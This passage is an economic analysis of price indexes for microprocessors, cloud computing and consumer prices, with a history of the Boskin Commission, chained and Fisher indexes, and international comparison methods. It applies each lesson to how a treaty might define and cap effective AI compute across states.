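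Byrne and colleagues also argue, without using a regression, that prices at constant quality fell by more than 11 percent a year between 2000 and 2013. The average list price of newly introduced chips fell at that rate even though the chips were improving. But the 11 percent figure covers only chips with SPEC scores, whose average launch price fell from $511 in 2000–2004 to $210 in 2010–2013. The average for other chips fell only from $198 to $170. To check whether leaving out those chips biased their results, Byrne and colleagues compared matched-model indexes for the two groups and found that they fell at similar rates. This check is not very reassuring, because they consider matched-model indexes unreliable for the later years.

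They also acknowledged that it was puzzling for official computer prices to be falling so slowly if processors were getting cheaper so quickly (quoted in Newswise's *New Study Suggests That Rapid Innovation in Semiconductors Provides Hope*). They suspected that the computer indexes had measurement problems too.

### The reply from BLS

Sawyer and So (2018), in *A new approach for quality-adjusting PPI microprocessors*, rebuilt the preferred index with Intel's public data for 2009 to 2013 and got a fall of 45 percent a year, close to the original 42. They then showed how much depended on the choice of score. Byrne and colleagues had used SPEC's "speed" score, which times one task at a time. SPEC's "rate" score measures how much work a chip gets through when it runs several tasks at once. These are three of Intel's chips:

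| Chip | Cores | Speed score | Rate score | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i3-6100 | 2 | 73 | 132 | $117 |
| i7-4790K | 4 | 71 | 183 | $339 |
| i7-5960X | 8 | 72 | 328 | $999 |

The $999 chip has a slightly lower speed score than the $117 one. When Sawyer and So used the rate score instead, the estimated price decline shrank to 30 percent a year, although Byrne and colleagues had reported that the choice made little difference. When they used both scores and added cores, clock speeds, cache, power use and other characteristics, the estimated decline shrank to 9 percent a year. Sawyer and So also ran all 512 possible combinations of their nine variables. The average decline was 14 percent a year, and the original specification gave the largest decline.

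Much of the gap comes from *b*, the coefficient on performance. In the regression on speed scores, *b* is about 2.9, so a chip that is 10 percent faster is predicted to cost 32 percent more. If every chip gets 10 percent faster and prices don't change, the quality-adjusted price falls 24 percent. With the rate score, *b* is about 1.6, and the same improvement counts as a 14 percent fall. Sawyer and So suspect that the original regression left out important variables. If so, buyers of the faster chips were also paying for extra cores and cache, and the coefficient on speed included the value of these omitted features, as the coefficient on ice-cube trays did for other features in the refrigerator study.

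Adding variables does not always improve the index, though. In the nine-variable regression, the coefficient on the speed score has the "wrong" sign. There is also no particular reason to prefer the average of the 512 regressions, since a quarter of them contain neither SPEC score.

A cruder calculation favors BLS. Adams and Sawyer report the average scores of Intel's desktop chips on PassMark, a commercial benchmark that tests all of a chip's cores. For chips priced between $200 and $299, the average rose from 3,484 in early 2009 to 11,221 in late 2019. That is about 11.5 percent a year, so the price of a unit of performance fell by about 10 percent a year. The comparison covers a longer period. It also counts a chip with twice the score as two chips, which a quota would probably do too, as H100-equivalents already do. The simple ratio may therefore suit a quota better than either side's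 regression.

### Flamm's objections

Flamm, an economist at the University of Texas, also rejects the finding that processor prices kept falling as fast as before. He calls it "most likely an artifact of omitted variables" and points out that price declines for memory chips had slowed too, generally to half their historical rate or less.

One of his objections is that a single benchmark score can become a poor measure of what users need, as clock speed did, but less visibly. A few chip characteristics explain 99 percent of the variation in processors' benchmark scores, but the importance of each characteristic differs greatly from one benchmark to another. SPEC weights its tasks equally and keeps those weights fixed for years, while the software people run keeps changing.

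Flamm also argues that a regression should include chip characteristics even if a benchmark measures performance perfectly, because characteristics affect production costs and therefore prices. That is a good argument for including them in price indexes but not in quotas, for the same reason that monitoring hardware should not count as compute.

### What BLS does now

BLS accepted that its old method had understated the price decline, "but not dramatically so". Its own hedonic models show desktop processor prices falling by about 11 percent a year from 2009 to 2017. BLS stopped publishing a separate microprocessor index in 2015. In February 2018 it began using a hedonic model for desktop processors in its indexes for integrated microcircuits, according to its *PPI Introduces Hedonic Price Estimation for Integrated Microcircuits Indexes* (2018).

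Every quarter, BLS compares the current quarter with the one before, using chips that have been on the market for no more than about 15 months. The regression always includes the PassMark score. To choose the other characteristics, BLS splits the data into ten parts, estimates candidate models on nine and predicts the prices in the tenth. It does this for each part in turn and repeats the whole procedure 500 times with different splits. It uses the prediction errors to decide how many characteristics to include, then picks the set of that size that best fits the full data.

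The first estimate was a price rise of 0.7 percent, with a standard error of about six percentage points. In that regression, doubling the PassMark score while keeping the number of cores and threads the same raised the predicted price by only about 12 percent, an effect not statistically distinguishable from zero. (A thread is a sequence of instructions that a core can process.) If Intel had doubled performance without adding cores or threads, the index would hardly have reflected the improvement unless buyers had started paying noticeably more for such chips.

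The list of characteristics can also change every quarter. This does little harm in a price index, because BLS uses only the time effect, but in a quota it would be another reason the weights could change even when the chips had not.

Adams and Sawyer tested the method on simulated chips whose prices never changed between introduction and withdrawal. In samples of realistic size, its errors were smaller than those of more elaborate hedonic methods, mainly because its estimates varied less. They add that no one can claim a formula gives the one true inflation rate without making assumptions about what buyers want from chips or how makers produce them.

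### Pricing the parts of a computer

BLS took a different approach in the consumer price index, which covers household purchases. From January 1998 to September 2003, it based its quality adjustments for personal computers on hedonic regressions. It judged the adjustments for chip speed unreliable and never applied them, even though chip speed is one of a computer's most important characteristics.

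The regressions had been hard to keep current because components changed quickly. BLS replaced them with attribute cost adjustment, which values an improvement by looking up what the better part costs. For desktops, analysts kept a database of 250 to 300 component prices in seven categories and updated it monthly from manufacturers' websites and price-comparison sites.

Suppose a price collector has been following an $800 computer and switches to an $820 model with a better processor and a larger hard drive. In the database, the new processor costs $40 more than the old one and the new drive costs $20 more. The analyst subtracts this $60 difference from $820, compares the resulting $760 with $800, and records a 5 percent fall in price.

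From January 2000, BLS also told price collectors to switch every six months to a computer with up-to-date components, instead of waiting as before for the old model to go off sale. This practice, called directed substitution, brought new technology into the index sooner.

Attribute cost adjustment is simple and easy to audit, but it works only if component prices differ when quality does. The i5-6400 and the i5-7400 both had a list price of $182, so an analyst using Intel's list would value the improvement from one to the other at zero. Sticky prices would thus undermine this method, as they did the matched-model index.

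### Servers, cloud computing and AI chips

Most AI computation takes place in data centers, so for a quota, how a price index treats server processors matters more than how it treats desktop processors. BLS extended its hedonic method to server processors with the July 2018 data, according to its *PPI Introduces Hedonic Price Estimation for Server Microprocessors* (2018).

Cloud computing is harder to measure, because customers rent a share of a machine and may not notice when the provider replaces the processor. In 2017 Amazon offered a new generation of rented machines at the old price and advertised 14 percent better performance. When a cloud service changed, BLS assumed that its price had moved in line with the average for similar services, which does not directly account for better hardware. TechTarget's *Server prices drop while cloud costs rise in PPI data* reports BLS figures for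 May 2023, in which server prices fell 3.9 percent in a month, while cloud prices had risen 2.3 percent since the third quarter of 2022. Unmeasured improvements in the cloud providers' machines could explain some of that gap.

In 2023 BLS economists tested hedonic models on prices from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Amazon had published its own rating of the processing power in each service, so they could compare a model that used this rating with one that used processor characteristics. The two models gave similar results in the only two quarters in which Amazon's quality-adjusted prices changed, with a fall of about 3 percent in one and a rise of about 7 percent in the other. Neither change was statistically significant. The comparison was useful because Microsoft and Google had no such rating, and Amazon had stopped publishing its own by 2021. *Hedonic price adjustment techniques*, a paper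 on the BLS website, describes continuing work on a cloud model.

The two BLS notices of 2018 concern general-purpose processors. An AI accelerator such as Nvidia's H100 does far more arithmetic in parallel, and its cores are not comparable with a desktop chip's, so a hedonic model for accelerators would need other characteristics. The obvious candidate is peak operations per second, which American export controls already use as a legal measure. Like clock speed, it is easy to look up, but it does not measure how much of that peak a chip reaches on real work.

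## The Boskin Commission and an index that sets payments

Like an error in a microprocessor index, an error in the Consumer Price Index (CPI) distorts economic statistics, but it also changes how much money people receive. BLS calculates the CPI from the prices of what households buy, and the federal government has used it to adjust Social Security pensions since 1975. The government began using it to adjust income tax brackets in 1985, according to the Institute for Policy Innovation. By the mid-1990s, slightly under a third of federal spending rose automatically with consumer prices. A quota unit would have the same kind of legal force, because every party's limit would depend on it.

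In January 1995 Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that the CPI overstated inflation by perhaps 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points a year (Hulten 1997, *Quality Change in the CPI*). Congress was trying to balance the budget, and a lower CPI would reduce spending and raise revenue without a vote to cut pensions or increase tax rates. The Senate Finance Committee appointed five economists to review the index. Michael Boskin, who had chaired George H. W. Bush's Council of Economic Advisers, led the group. The other members were Griliches, Gordon, Dale Jorgenson and Ellen Dulberger, one of the IBM economists behind the 1985 computer index.

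### A bias of 1.1 percentage points

The Boskin Commission's *Toward A More Accurate Measure Of The Cost Of Living* (1996) estimated that the CPI would overstate the rise in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points a year, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6. By the cost of living, the commission meant the least a household must spend to stay as well off as before. The estimate had four parts:

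| Source of bias | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Substitution between categories of goods | 0.15 |
| Substitution within categories | 0.25 |
| Shift to cheaper stores | 0.10 |
| Quality change and new products | 0.60 |

Substitution bias comes from pricing a fixed basket. In the commission's example, beef and chicken both cost $1 a pound and a household buys a pound of each. Beef then rises to $1.60 and chicken falls to $0.80, so a fixed-basket index rises by 20 percent. But the household switches to mostly chicken, and its new basket costs only 3 percent more than it would have at the old prices. The commission put the true increase between these two figures, at about 11 percent.

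The store bias arose because BLS did not directly compare a discount store's prices with those of the shop it displaced. It assumed that the lower prices reflected worse service, so the money households saved by switching stores did not lower the index.

A bias of 1.1 percentage points a year compounds to about 14 percent over a dozen years. Using projections from the Congressional Budget Office, the commission calculated that the bias would add $148 billion to the federal deficit in 2006 and $691 billion to the national debt by then. Only Social Security, health care and defense would cost more. About a third of the effect came from lost tax revenue, and most of the rest from higher payments.

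Errors in an AI unit would compound much faster. Suppose the drafters of a quota assume that algorithmic progress is threefold a year, when the true figure is fourfold. After five years the quota would permit about 4.2 times as much effective compute as they intended.

### How the commission reached its quality figure

The commission, which had no research budget, divided the CPI into 27 categories, estimated a quality bias for each, and weighted the estimates by each category's share of spending. Two BLS economists, Moulton and Moses, sorted the 27 estimates by the evidence behind them in *Addressing the Quality Change Issue in the Consumer Price Index* (1997). The commission had set eight at zero. It had drawn six from existing studies, often by extending a result for one product to similar ones, and based four on its own research or rough calculations. For the remaining nine, it had described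 possible sources of bias and then chosen a number.

For food, one of the nine, the commission asked how much a shopper would pay to choose from a modern supermarket's range instead of the narrower range of 30 years earlier. It suggested 10 percent for most groceries and 20 percent for fresh produce, and spread these over the 30 years to get biases of 0.3 and 0.6 percent a year. It called the figures conservative but gave no data on what shoppers would pay.

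The nine categories made up about 31 percent of the index, but at the commission's rates they contributed only about 0.11 of the 0.61 points of quality bias. But judgment also shaped the figures that started from data. Gordon had compared the CPI for clothing with prices in the Sears catalog and found a gap of 1.92 percent a year, which the commission cut to 1.0 to be cautious.

Medical care mattered more. The commission assigned doctors' and hospital services a bias of 3 percent a year, which contributed over a quarter of the total. Moulton and Moses thought this estimate rested largely on two studies, one of cataract surgery and one of heart attacks. Two treatments are thin evidence for the whole of medicine, but the heart-attack study shows how much the choice of index can matter. Between 1983 and 1994, an index of treatment costs rose 3.3 percent a year, while an index that also valued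 patients' longer lives fell 1.1 percent a year. Defining an AI unit involves a similar choice between counting operations and testing the finished model.

### The reply from BLS economists

Moulton and Moses checked several of the commission's figures with simple calculations. The commission had assigned gasoline a bias of 0.25 percent a year for ten years, or 2.5 percent in all, because drivers could now pay by card at the pump. Moulton and Moses supposed that paying this way saved two minutes per visit and that a driver's time was worth $18 an hour. The saving was 60 cents on ten gallons, or about 4.5 percent of the price. They guessed that a quarter of customers paid at the pump, which brought the bias down to about 1.1 percent, less than half the commission's figure.

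Their objection on housing was more serious, because shelter made up 28 percent of the index. The commission had assumed that the average apartment grew by at least 20 percent between 1976 and 1993, but government surveys suggested about 6 percent. After making that and other corrections, Moulton and Moses thought the CPI was more likely to understate rent increases slightly than to overstate them.

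Gordon replied in a comment published with the Moulton and Moses paper. He accepted some of the criticism but pointed out that produce, shelter and gasoline together accounted for only 0.08 of the 0.61 points. He added that assuming zero bias wherever nobody had done research was just as subjective as extending results from one category to another. His argument is a good defense of estimating the bias, but the estimate is still not precise enough to set a payment.

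The other objection was that BLS already made large quality adjustments. Every month about 4 percent of the items in its sample had disappeared from the shops and had to be replaced. BLS often handled these replacements with the "link" method. If the new item cost 5 percent more than the old one, and similar goods had risen by 2 percent that month, BLS counted 2 percent as inflation and treated the rest as better quality. Clothing makers and others often raise prices when they bring out new models, so this method can credit them with improvements they never made.

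Moulton and Moses calculated that without any such adjustments, measured inflation for the items they studied would have been 3.92 percent in 1995 instead of 2.16 percent. That suggests 1.76 percentage points of quality adjustment, but the figure depends heavily on the averaging method. If one replacement is twice as good as the old item and another is half as good, the ordinary average of +100 and −50 percent is a 25 percent improvement, while in logarithms the two changes cancel out. A logarithmic average gave 0.44 points, and leaving out extreme cases reduced it to 0.28.

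An earlier draft put the adjustment at 2.56 points, and many people cited that figure before the revision. An article in the New York Review of Books reported that some economists thought BLS might be overestimating quality improvements by as much as the commission thought it was underestimating them. Gordon replied that nearly all of the 1.76 points came from procedures that involved no judgment of quality, such as replacing a blue raincoat with a black one. Moulton and Moses concluded only that the bias could go in either direction, though they agreed with the commission that the CPI overstated price increases for medical care and appliances.

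### Whose cost of living

Even a perfect measure of quality would leave open whose standard of living the index should track. Deaton (1998) argued in *Getting Prices Right* that differences in people's incomes, tastes and needs cast serious doubt on the cost-of-living approach, because a single CPI has to cover everyone. He accepted that the CPI probably overstated the rise in the cost of living, but was less sure that BLS had any sound way to improve it quickly.

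In the discussion of Moulton and Moses's paper, the economist James Duesenberry said that cheaper computers and televisions with 150 channels matter to well-off households, whereas pensioners care more about rent and food. Robert Hall disagreed about televisions, saying that poorer households also buy them. The commission had found no compelling evidence that living costs rose at different rates for different groups, but the data were poor. BLS collects prices from shops, so it does not know which households pay them.

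A harder problem is that counting longer life as an improvement in medical care lowers the index, and therefore pensions. William Nordhaus questioned whether the government should reduce pensioners' annual benefits simply because they were living longer. Katharine Abraham, then the BLS commissioner, doubted that voters would accept being told that, because an operation had improved, the government would not cover its full price.

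A quota would distribute gains just as unevenly. If one laboratory discovers a much better training method and keeps it secret, an index based on the best algorithms rises, and every other party loses physical compute to offset a capability it does not have. An index based on average practice avoids this but lets the leading laboratory exceed the intended limit.

### Correction or benefit cut

Supporters saw a lower CPI as a correction to a measurement, while opponents saw it as a way to cut benefits without admitting it. Morris (1996), in *Getting the Prices Right*, attacked the "preposterous notion of reducing inflation by congressional fiat". Deaton (1997), in *Letter from America*, described a contest in which government economists faced distinguished academics and largely conservative politicians.

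Both descriptions were fair. If Congress meant only to protect pensioners from inflation, an upward bias in the index gave them more money than lawmakers intended. But correcting the bias would still have given them less than existing law promised, and many had planned their retirement around that law. A treaty body that raised its estimate of algorithmic progress would create the same dispute. It could say it was holding the limit on capability constant, while a state that had to switch off chips would call this a cut.

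The New York Times (1996) described three ways to act on the commission's findings. Congress and the administration could direct BLS to change the CPI, create a separate index for benefits, or subtract a fixed amount from the CPI by law. BLS thought the commission had overstated the problem and seemed unlikely to cooperate. The commission had made separate recommendations to BLS and to Congress, including a proposal that legislators subtract some or all of the bias, but Congress did not do so.

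The three routes divide responsibility differently. Subtracting a fixed amount leaves the statisticians alone and makes legislators answerable for the number, but the number soon goes out of date. Ordering a change in the index makes a political decision look technical. Congress eventually chose between two published indexes. The tax law of December 2017 moved the income tax brackets from the ordinary CPI to the chained CPI, which BLS had published since 2002 and which allows for substitution between categories. The chained index usually rises more slowly, so the brackets also rise more slowly and people pay more tax over time. Social Security pensions stayed on a version of the older index.

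### The 2002 panel and later estimates

BLS also asked for its own outside review, which became the National Research Council's *At What Price?* (2002). The review panel could not agree on whether the CPI should aim to be a cost-of-living index. Some members doubted that anyone could define a constant standard of living while goods kept changing. The whole panel still agreed on the specific recommendations, which suggests that a quota body could settle many working rules without first agreeing on what capability is.

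The panel recommended limiting the index to private goods and services and holding everything else constant, including crime, life expectancy and the environment. It also recommended not counting the arrival of a wholly new product as a price cut, even if the product made people better off. The panel doubted that economists could measure such gains well enough, and some members doubted that the gains belonged in a price index at all.

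The National Research Council explains the difficulty with an imaginary gasoline that takes every car 25 percent farther. Drivers want miles, so the analyst prices miles, and the cost falls from 5 cents to 4 cents a mile. This method fails when a product does something that no earlier product did, as the first mobile phones did. Effective compute works like the gasoline example when a better algorithm reaches an old level of capability with fewer operations. The measure gives no guidance when a model can do something new, which is the case a quota's drafters would worry about most.

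The panel called hedonic regression the most promising way to adjust prices explicitly for quality and wanted BLS to research it further, but recommended "a more cautious integration" of the results into the CPI. The results so far had not alarmed the panel, since extending hedonic adjustments to appliances and electronics had hardly changed those parts of the index. The panel was concerned about credibility, because economists had little experience of using such models across many kinds of goods. It wanted independent experts to review the models before they affected the official figure. Doing the research and review first makes sense for an AI index too, because a method can be good enough for research long before governments should make it binding.

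By the time GAO, Congress's auditor, published its review *Consumer Price Index* (2000), the Bureau of Labor Statistics had made seven changes to its CPI methods since the Boskin report and announced three more. The bureau adopted a formula that allows for substitution within most categories, which it had been studying before the commission recommended it, but it had no similarly ready solution for quality change.

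In 1998 Boskin and the other commissioners wrote that they saw no reason to change their estimate of 1.1 points. In *The Boskin Commission Report* (2006), Gordon distinguishes what the commission should have concluded about 1995–96 from how biased the CPI remained after the changes. Moulton, who had criticized the commission in 1997, put the remaining bias at about 0.85 points in a 2018 paper for the Brookings Institution. More than two decades of work had narrowed the disagreement about the total bias, but the CPI was still biased.

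### Why the CPI keeps its old mistakes

BLS normally does not revise the CPI after publication. A revision would raise the question of whether to recalculate pensions, taxes and private contracts that had used the original figure. The Bureau of Economic Analysis could correct its computer figures in 1986 because nobody's income depended on them.

The cost of this rule can be large. Until 1983 BLS measured homeowners' costs from house prices, mortgage rates and similar expenses. It then switched to measuring what owners would pay to rent their homes. In 1985 it made the same change to the index used for pensions, without revising the earlier figures. By 1984 the pension index was 4.7 percent higher than it would have been under the new method, and pensions kept the excess. A Treasury study cited by the Boskin Commission estimated that this had added $271 billion to the federal debt by 1996,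 including interest. The commission said nobody would suggest undoing the overpayments.

Some mistakes also take years to find. In 1978 BLS changed how it sampled and combined prices, and accidentally biased the index upward. Marshall Reinsdorf, a BLS economist, discovered the bias 15 years later. BLS corrected it in stages, announcing one change on March 29, 1996, to take effect with the June index. Together the corrections lowered measured inflation by about 0.24 percentage points a year, but they did not apply to earlier years.

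The commission wanted two indexes, a prompt monthly one and an annual one that BLS would revise as better data arrived. The chained CPI now goes through several revisions, so the 2017 tax law had to specify which version counts. The law uses the latest values available when BLS first publishes the August index. Later revisions do not change tax brackets already set, but the law calculates each year's brackets from a fixed base year, so a revision can still correct the next year's brackets.

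A compute quota could use the same rule. The treaty body would set each year's limit from its latest estimate of progress since the base year, and a state that had complied with the published limit would remain in compliance even if the body later revised that estimate. This would prevent the retroactive breaches that a revised hardware index could cause. It would not undo the training of a model that a mistaken limit had allowed, whereas Congress can recover an overpayment through later taxes.

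### Who can dismiss the statistician

When an index sets payments, people also need to trust that nobody has adjusted it for political reasons. A report on the Hoover Institution website calls public confidence in American statistics "a valuable social asset" and warns against squandering it. BLS is part of the Department of Labor, but career staff calculate its figures, and the Senate confirms its commissioner for a four-year term.

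On August 1, 2025, President Trump dismissed the BLS commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, about a year and a half into her term. Hours earlier, BLS had reported weak job growth for July and lowered its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. Trump accused the agency of rigging the figures but offered no evidence. BLS routinely revises its job estimates as more employers answer its survey.

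The dismissal showed that a fixed term gave the commissioner little protection and that she could lose her job over a routine revision. The dispute did not concern the CPI, however, and the dismissal does not prove that anyone later changed a number. The head of a treaty's technical body would be more exposed than the commissioner was. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues gives that official emergency power over the compute thresholds, and the United States or China could have strong reasons to want the estimate changed or the official replaced.

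## Chained indexes and why their parts do not add up

Measures of production can have a substitution bias like the one the Boskin Commission found in the CPI. Valuing output at a past year's prices overstates growth, because the goods whose sales grow fastest tend to be those whose prices have fallen. Computers made this bias too large to ignore, and in January 1996 BEA switched to a chained index, which updates its weights every period and multiplies the changes together.

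The new index measured growth better, but its figures for the parts of the economy no longer added up to the total. This matters for states that share a compute cap, because they have to divide the cap among themselves. It hardly matters for the chained CPI used to adjust tax brackets, because nobody has to divide the CPI among taxpayers.

### Three ways to weight the same chips

Suppose an old chip costs $10 in year 1 and $5 in year 2, while a new chip costs $20 and then $16. State A has 100 old chips and 10 new ones in year 1, and 60 old and 40 new in year 2. Its number of chips has fallen from 110 to 100, but new chips are worth more than old ones, so a volume index weights each type by its price:

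Laspeyres: *L* = Σ*p*₁*q*₂ / Σ*p*₁*q*₁

Paasche: *P* = Σ*p*₂*q*₂ / Σ*p*₂*q*₁

Fisher: *F* = √(*L* × *P*)

Here *p* is a price, *q* is a quantity, and the subscripts are years. The Laspeyres index uses the prices of the earlier year. At year-1 prices, the value of State A's chips rises 17 percent, from $1,200 to $1,400. The Paasche index uses the prices of the later year, and at those prices the value rises 42 percent, from $660 to $940. The Fisher index is the geometric mean of the two and shows a rise of 29 percent.

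Swapping the *p*'s and *q*'s gives the corresponding price indexes. The Boskin Commission's 11 percent for beef and chicken matches the Fisher price index, which is √(1.20 × 1.03), or about 1.11. BEA's 1985 composite computer index was a Paasche price index. Dividing spending by a Paasche price index gives a Laspeyres volume, so BEA was still valuing every computer at base-year prices.

Neither year's prices are a better basis for the index than the other's. The United Nations' *Measuring prices, volumes and productivity*, a draft chapter of the international manual on national accounts, recommends the Fisher index as the most suitable compromise. It also notes that the Laspeyres index usually gives the higher figure, because buyers favor what has become relatively cheap. State A instead bought more new chips even though they had become relatively more expensive, with one costing as much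 as two old chips in year 1 and as much as 3.2 in year 2. An owner might do this if the old chips were becoming obsolete.

### Why BEA gave up fixed weights

Suppose that in the base year a computer costs $1,000 and a car $10,000, so a car counts as ten computers. Later, a computer of the same power costs $100. A fixed-weight measure still treats ten extra computers as equal to an extra car, although ten computers now cost $1,000 instead of $10,000. The more computers people buy, the more this exaggerates growth.

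Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, calculated how fast the American economy grew in 1998 with four different base years:

| Base year for prices | Growth of real GDP in 1998 |
|---|---|
| 1995 | 4.5% |
| 1990 | 6.5% |
| 1980 | 18.8% |
| 1970 | 37.4% |

These figures probably understate the problem, because Whelan, an economist at the Federal Reserve, worked with broader categories of goods than BEA does. BEA's usual remedy had been to move the base year forward about every five years. That improved the recent figures but made the older ones worse, and it revised growth in a predictable direction.

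BEA had kept fixed weights partly because users liked figures that added up. Landefeld and Parker explain in *Preview of the Comprehensive Revision of the National Income and Product Accounts* that additive figures let users regroup the components and check BEA's calculations. BEA could tolerate the bias from fixed weights while it was small. But energy and food prices had begun to cause problems even before computers did, and BEA was already publishing chained measures alongside the official ones.

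In January 1996 the chained Fisher index became the official measure. BEA also used the Fisher formula wherever it could inside its computer price indexes, according to Strassner and Wasshausen. The Bureau of Economic Analysis introduced new data and definitions at the same time, but it reported separately how much the formula had changed average annual growth:

| Period | Growth before revision | Growth after revision | Effect of the new formula (points) |
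|---|---|---|---|
| 1959–87 | 3.1% | 3.4% | +0.3 |
| 1987–94 | 2.4% | 2.3% | −0.2 |
| Expansion of 1991–95 | 3.1% | 2.5% | −0.5 |

Using 1987 as the base year had overstated growth after that year. It had also understated earlier growth, because 1987 prices gave computers less weight than they had at the time. Landefeld and Grimm attribute about three-fifths of the half-point reduction in measured growth during the 1990s expansion to falling computer prices. The revision had a larger effect on business equipment, lowering its measured growth for 1987 to 1994 from 6.9 to 4.9 percent a year. The change in formula accounted for 1.4 points of that reduction.

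### Totals that no longer equal their parts

Statisticians convert a chained index into dollars by setting real GDP equal to actual GDP in a reference year and then applying the chained growth rates. They do the same for each component. The San Francisco Fed's *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data* notes that the resulting figures for consumption, investment, government purchases and net exports generally don't sum to real GDP. The United Nations adds that a single link destroys additivity, even between indexes that were additive before. In extreme cases, the total can grow faster or more slowly than every one of its parts.

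The discrepancy grows with distance from the reference year. Whelan added up BEA's 24 series for equipment investment, all in 1992 dollars. The sum was 15 percent larger than the official total for 1998 and 46 percent larger for 1960.

Economists who treated chained components as additive made serious mistakes. Subtracting real computer output from real GDP gives growth of 2.1 percent a year for the rest of the economy between 1996 and 1998, when the correct figure was 3.2 percent. Dividing real spending on information-processing equipment by all real equipment spending gives a share that rose from 7 percent in 1970 to 50 percent in 1998, while its share of the money actually spent rose from 22 to 34 percent.

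Inspectors would expect a country's stock of chips this year to equal last year's stock, minus the chips retired, plus those bought. This holds for each type of chip but not for chained totals. Whelan imagines two kinds of equipment that wear out at the same rate, one of which keeps getting cheaper relative to the other. Chained investment then grows faster than the chained stock indefinitely, so a country's recorded purchases for one year could in principle exceed its entire recorded stock.

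### Two states under one cap

State B has 20 old chips and 50 new ones in year 1, and 20 old and 90 new in year 2. It faces the same prices as State A. In year-1 money, their volumes are:

| | State A | State B | Sum | Both computed together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Year 2, Laspeyres | 1,400 | 2,000 | 3,400 | 3,400 |
| Year 2, Fisher | 1,547 | 2,026 | 3,573 | 3,602 |

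The Laspeyres volumes add up because they use the same prices in every state, $20 for a new chip and $10 for an old one. The Fisher volumes don't, because each state's index depends on its own mix of chips. The gap is less than 1 percent after one year, but Whelan's figures show that such gaps can widen over time.

Suppose the two states had agreed on a joint cap of 3,600, with 1,550 for A and 2,050 for B. Each would be within its own limit, yet their joint total would exceed the cap. The states could fix this by defining the joint total as the sum of the two national figures, 3,573. But if State A then sold one new chip to State B, A's volume would fall by about 24 and B's would rise by about 21. The joint total would drop by more than 3 although no chip had gone out of use, so the states could create room under the cap by moving chips between them.

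A formula of Whelan's offers a partial way out. It divides the growth of a Fisher total into contributions that do add up, by giving every unit of a product the same weight:

*c* = (*p*₁ + *p*₂/Π) × Δ*q* / Σ(*p*₁ + *p*₂/Π)*q*₁

Here Δ*q* is the change in the quantity of a product, and Π is the Fisher price index for the whole group. Applied to the two states together, the formula counts a new chip as about 2.5 old ones, between the year-1 ratio of 2 and the year-2 ratio of 3.2. State A contributes 312 of the joint increase and State B contributes 890, which brings their totals to 1,512 and 2,090. These totals sum to 3,602, and transferring a chip between the states adds to one total exactly what it subtracts from the other.

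But State B would now be over its limit of 2,050, whereas its own Fisher volume had put it under. Its count would also depend on State A's purchases, because those affect Π. And any Fisher index needs the prices of the year it measures, so neither state could work out in January whether a planned purchase would breach the cap in December. If the weights were additive and known in advance, a ministry could check a purchase with simple arithmetic.

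A treaty body can adjust for algorithmic progress without causing these problems if it multiplies every state's count by the same estimate of progress, because parts that added up before will still add up. The problems come from weights that change relative to one another or differ between states.

### When prices bounce

Chaining works well when prices and quantities move steadily in one direction, as they usually do under technological progress. It works badly when they jump and then return. Take a firm that rents two types of chip by the hour:

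| Week | Price of X | Price of Y | Hours of X | Hours of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | $2 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | $1 | $2 | 150 | 30 |
| 3 | $2 | $2 | 10 | 50 |
| 4 | $2 | $2 | 50 | 50 |

In week 2 the firm uses a discount to run work it had planned for later, so it needs less of chip X in week 3. By week 4 prices and quantities are back where they started. But the chained Fisher price index falls 34 percent in week 2 and rises only 37 percent in week 3, leaving it 9.5 percent below its starting level, and the matching volume index ends 10.6 percent too high. Economists call this failure to return to the starting level chain drift.

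Ivancic, Diewert and Fox (2009), in *Scanner Data, Time Aggregation and the Construction of Price Indexes*, measured how large the drift can get. They used 65 weeks of checkout records from more than 100 Australian supermarkets, covering 19 categories of goods. For toilet paper, a chained Fisher index rose 0.43 percent over the whole period when linked quarterly, fell 1.39 percent when linked monthly, and fell 20.14 percent when linked weekly. A chained Laspeyres index for the same product, linked weekly, rose 11,855 percent.

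Drift is a minor danger for a quota on ownership, because data-center chips go on sale far less often than toilet paper and a stock of installed chips changes slowly. A quota on use is more exposed, since customers can shift rented computation from one week to another. A firm that knew of the discount in advance could deliberately postpone work, which would put week 3 before week 2 and leave the chained volume 9.5 percent too low.

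Comparing each week directly with the first avoids drift, but fewer products match as time passes. Ivancic and colleagues therefore borrowed a method that economists use to compare countries, which cannot be chained in the usual way because they have no natural order.

### Comparing many countries at once

The International Comparison Program, which the World Bank coordinates, collects prices around the world to compare the size of economies. Fisher indexes between pairs of countries can contradict one another. For example, country A may be twice as large as B, and B twice as large as C, while a direct comparison of A and C gives a ratio of 4.2 instead of 4.

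The GEKS method, which takes its name from the initials of Gini, Eltetö, Köves and Szulc, removes the contradiction by averaging. It compares countries *j* and *k* through each of the *M* countries in turn and takes the geometric mean:

*G*ⱼₖ = [(*P*ⱼ₁/*P*ₖ₁) × (*P*ⱼ₂/*P*ₖ₂) × … × (*P*ⱼₘ/*P*ₖₘ)]^(1/*M*)

Each *P* is a Fisher price index between two countries. Ivancic and colleagues replaced countries with months and got an index free of drift. Adding a month would change all the earlier results, which is unacceptable for a CPI that is never revised, so they proposed calculating the index over a moving 13-month window and using only the latest monthly change.

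The Geary-Khamis method calculates a single international price, π, for each good and values every country's purchases at those prices:

πᵢ = Σⱼ(*p*ᵢⱼ/*e*ⱼ)*q*ᵢⱼ / Σⱼ*q*ᵢⱼ

*e*ⱼ = Σᵢ*p*ᵢⱼ*q*ᵢⱼ / Σᵢπᵢ*q*ᵢⱼ

The international price of good *i* is the average of what countries pay for it, weighted by how much each one buys. Before averaging, the method converts each country's prices with *e*ⱼ, an exchange rate based on purchasing power. That rate depends on the international prices, so statisticians solve for the rates and prices together.

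Under Geary-Khamis, a country's food, housing and machinery sum to its total, and the countries' totals sum to the total for the whole group. But large, rich countries dominate the international prices. If a haircut costs $2 in a poor country and $20 in a rich one, the method values the poor country's many haircuts at close to $20 each and makes its economy look too large. The early rounds of the program used Geary-Khamis, while the rounds since 2011 have used GEKS. GEKS treats countries more evenly, and users can still sum the countries' totals, but the components of a country's economy no longer sum to its GDP.

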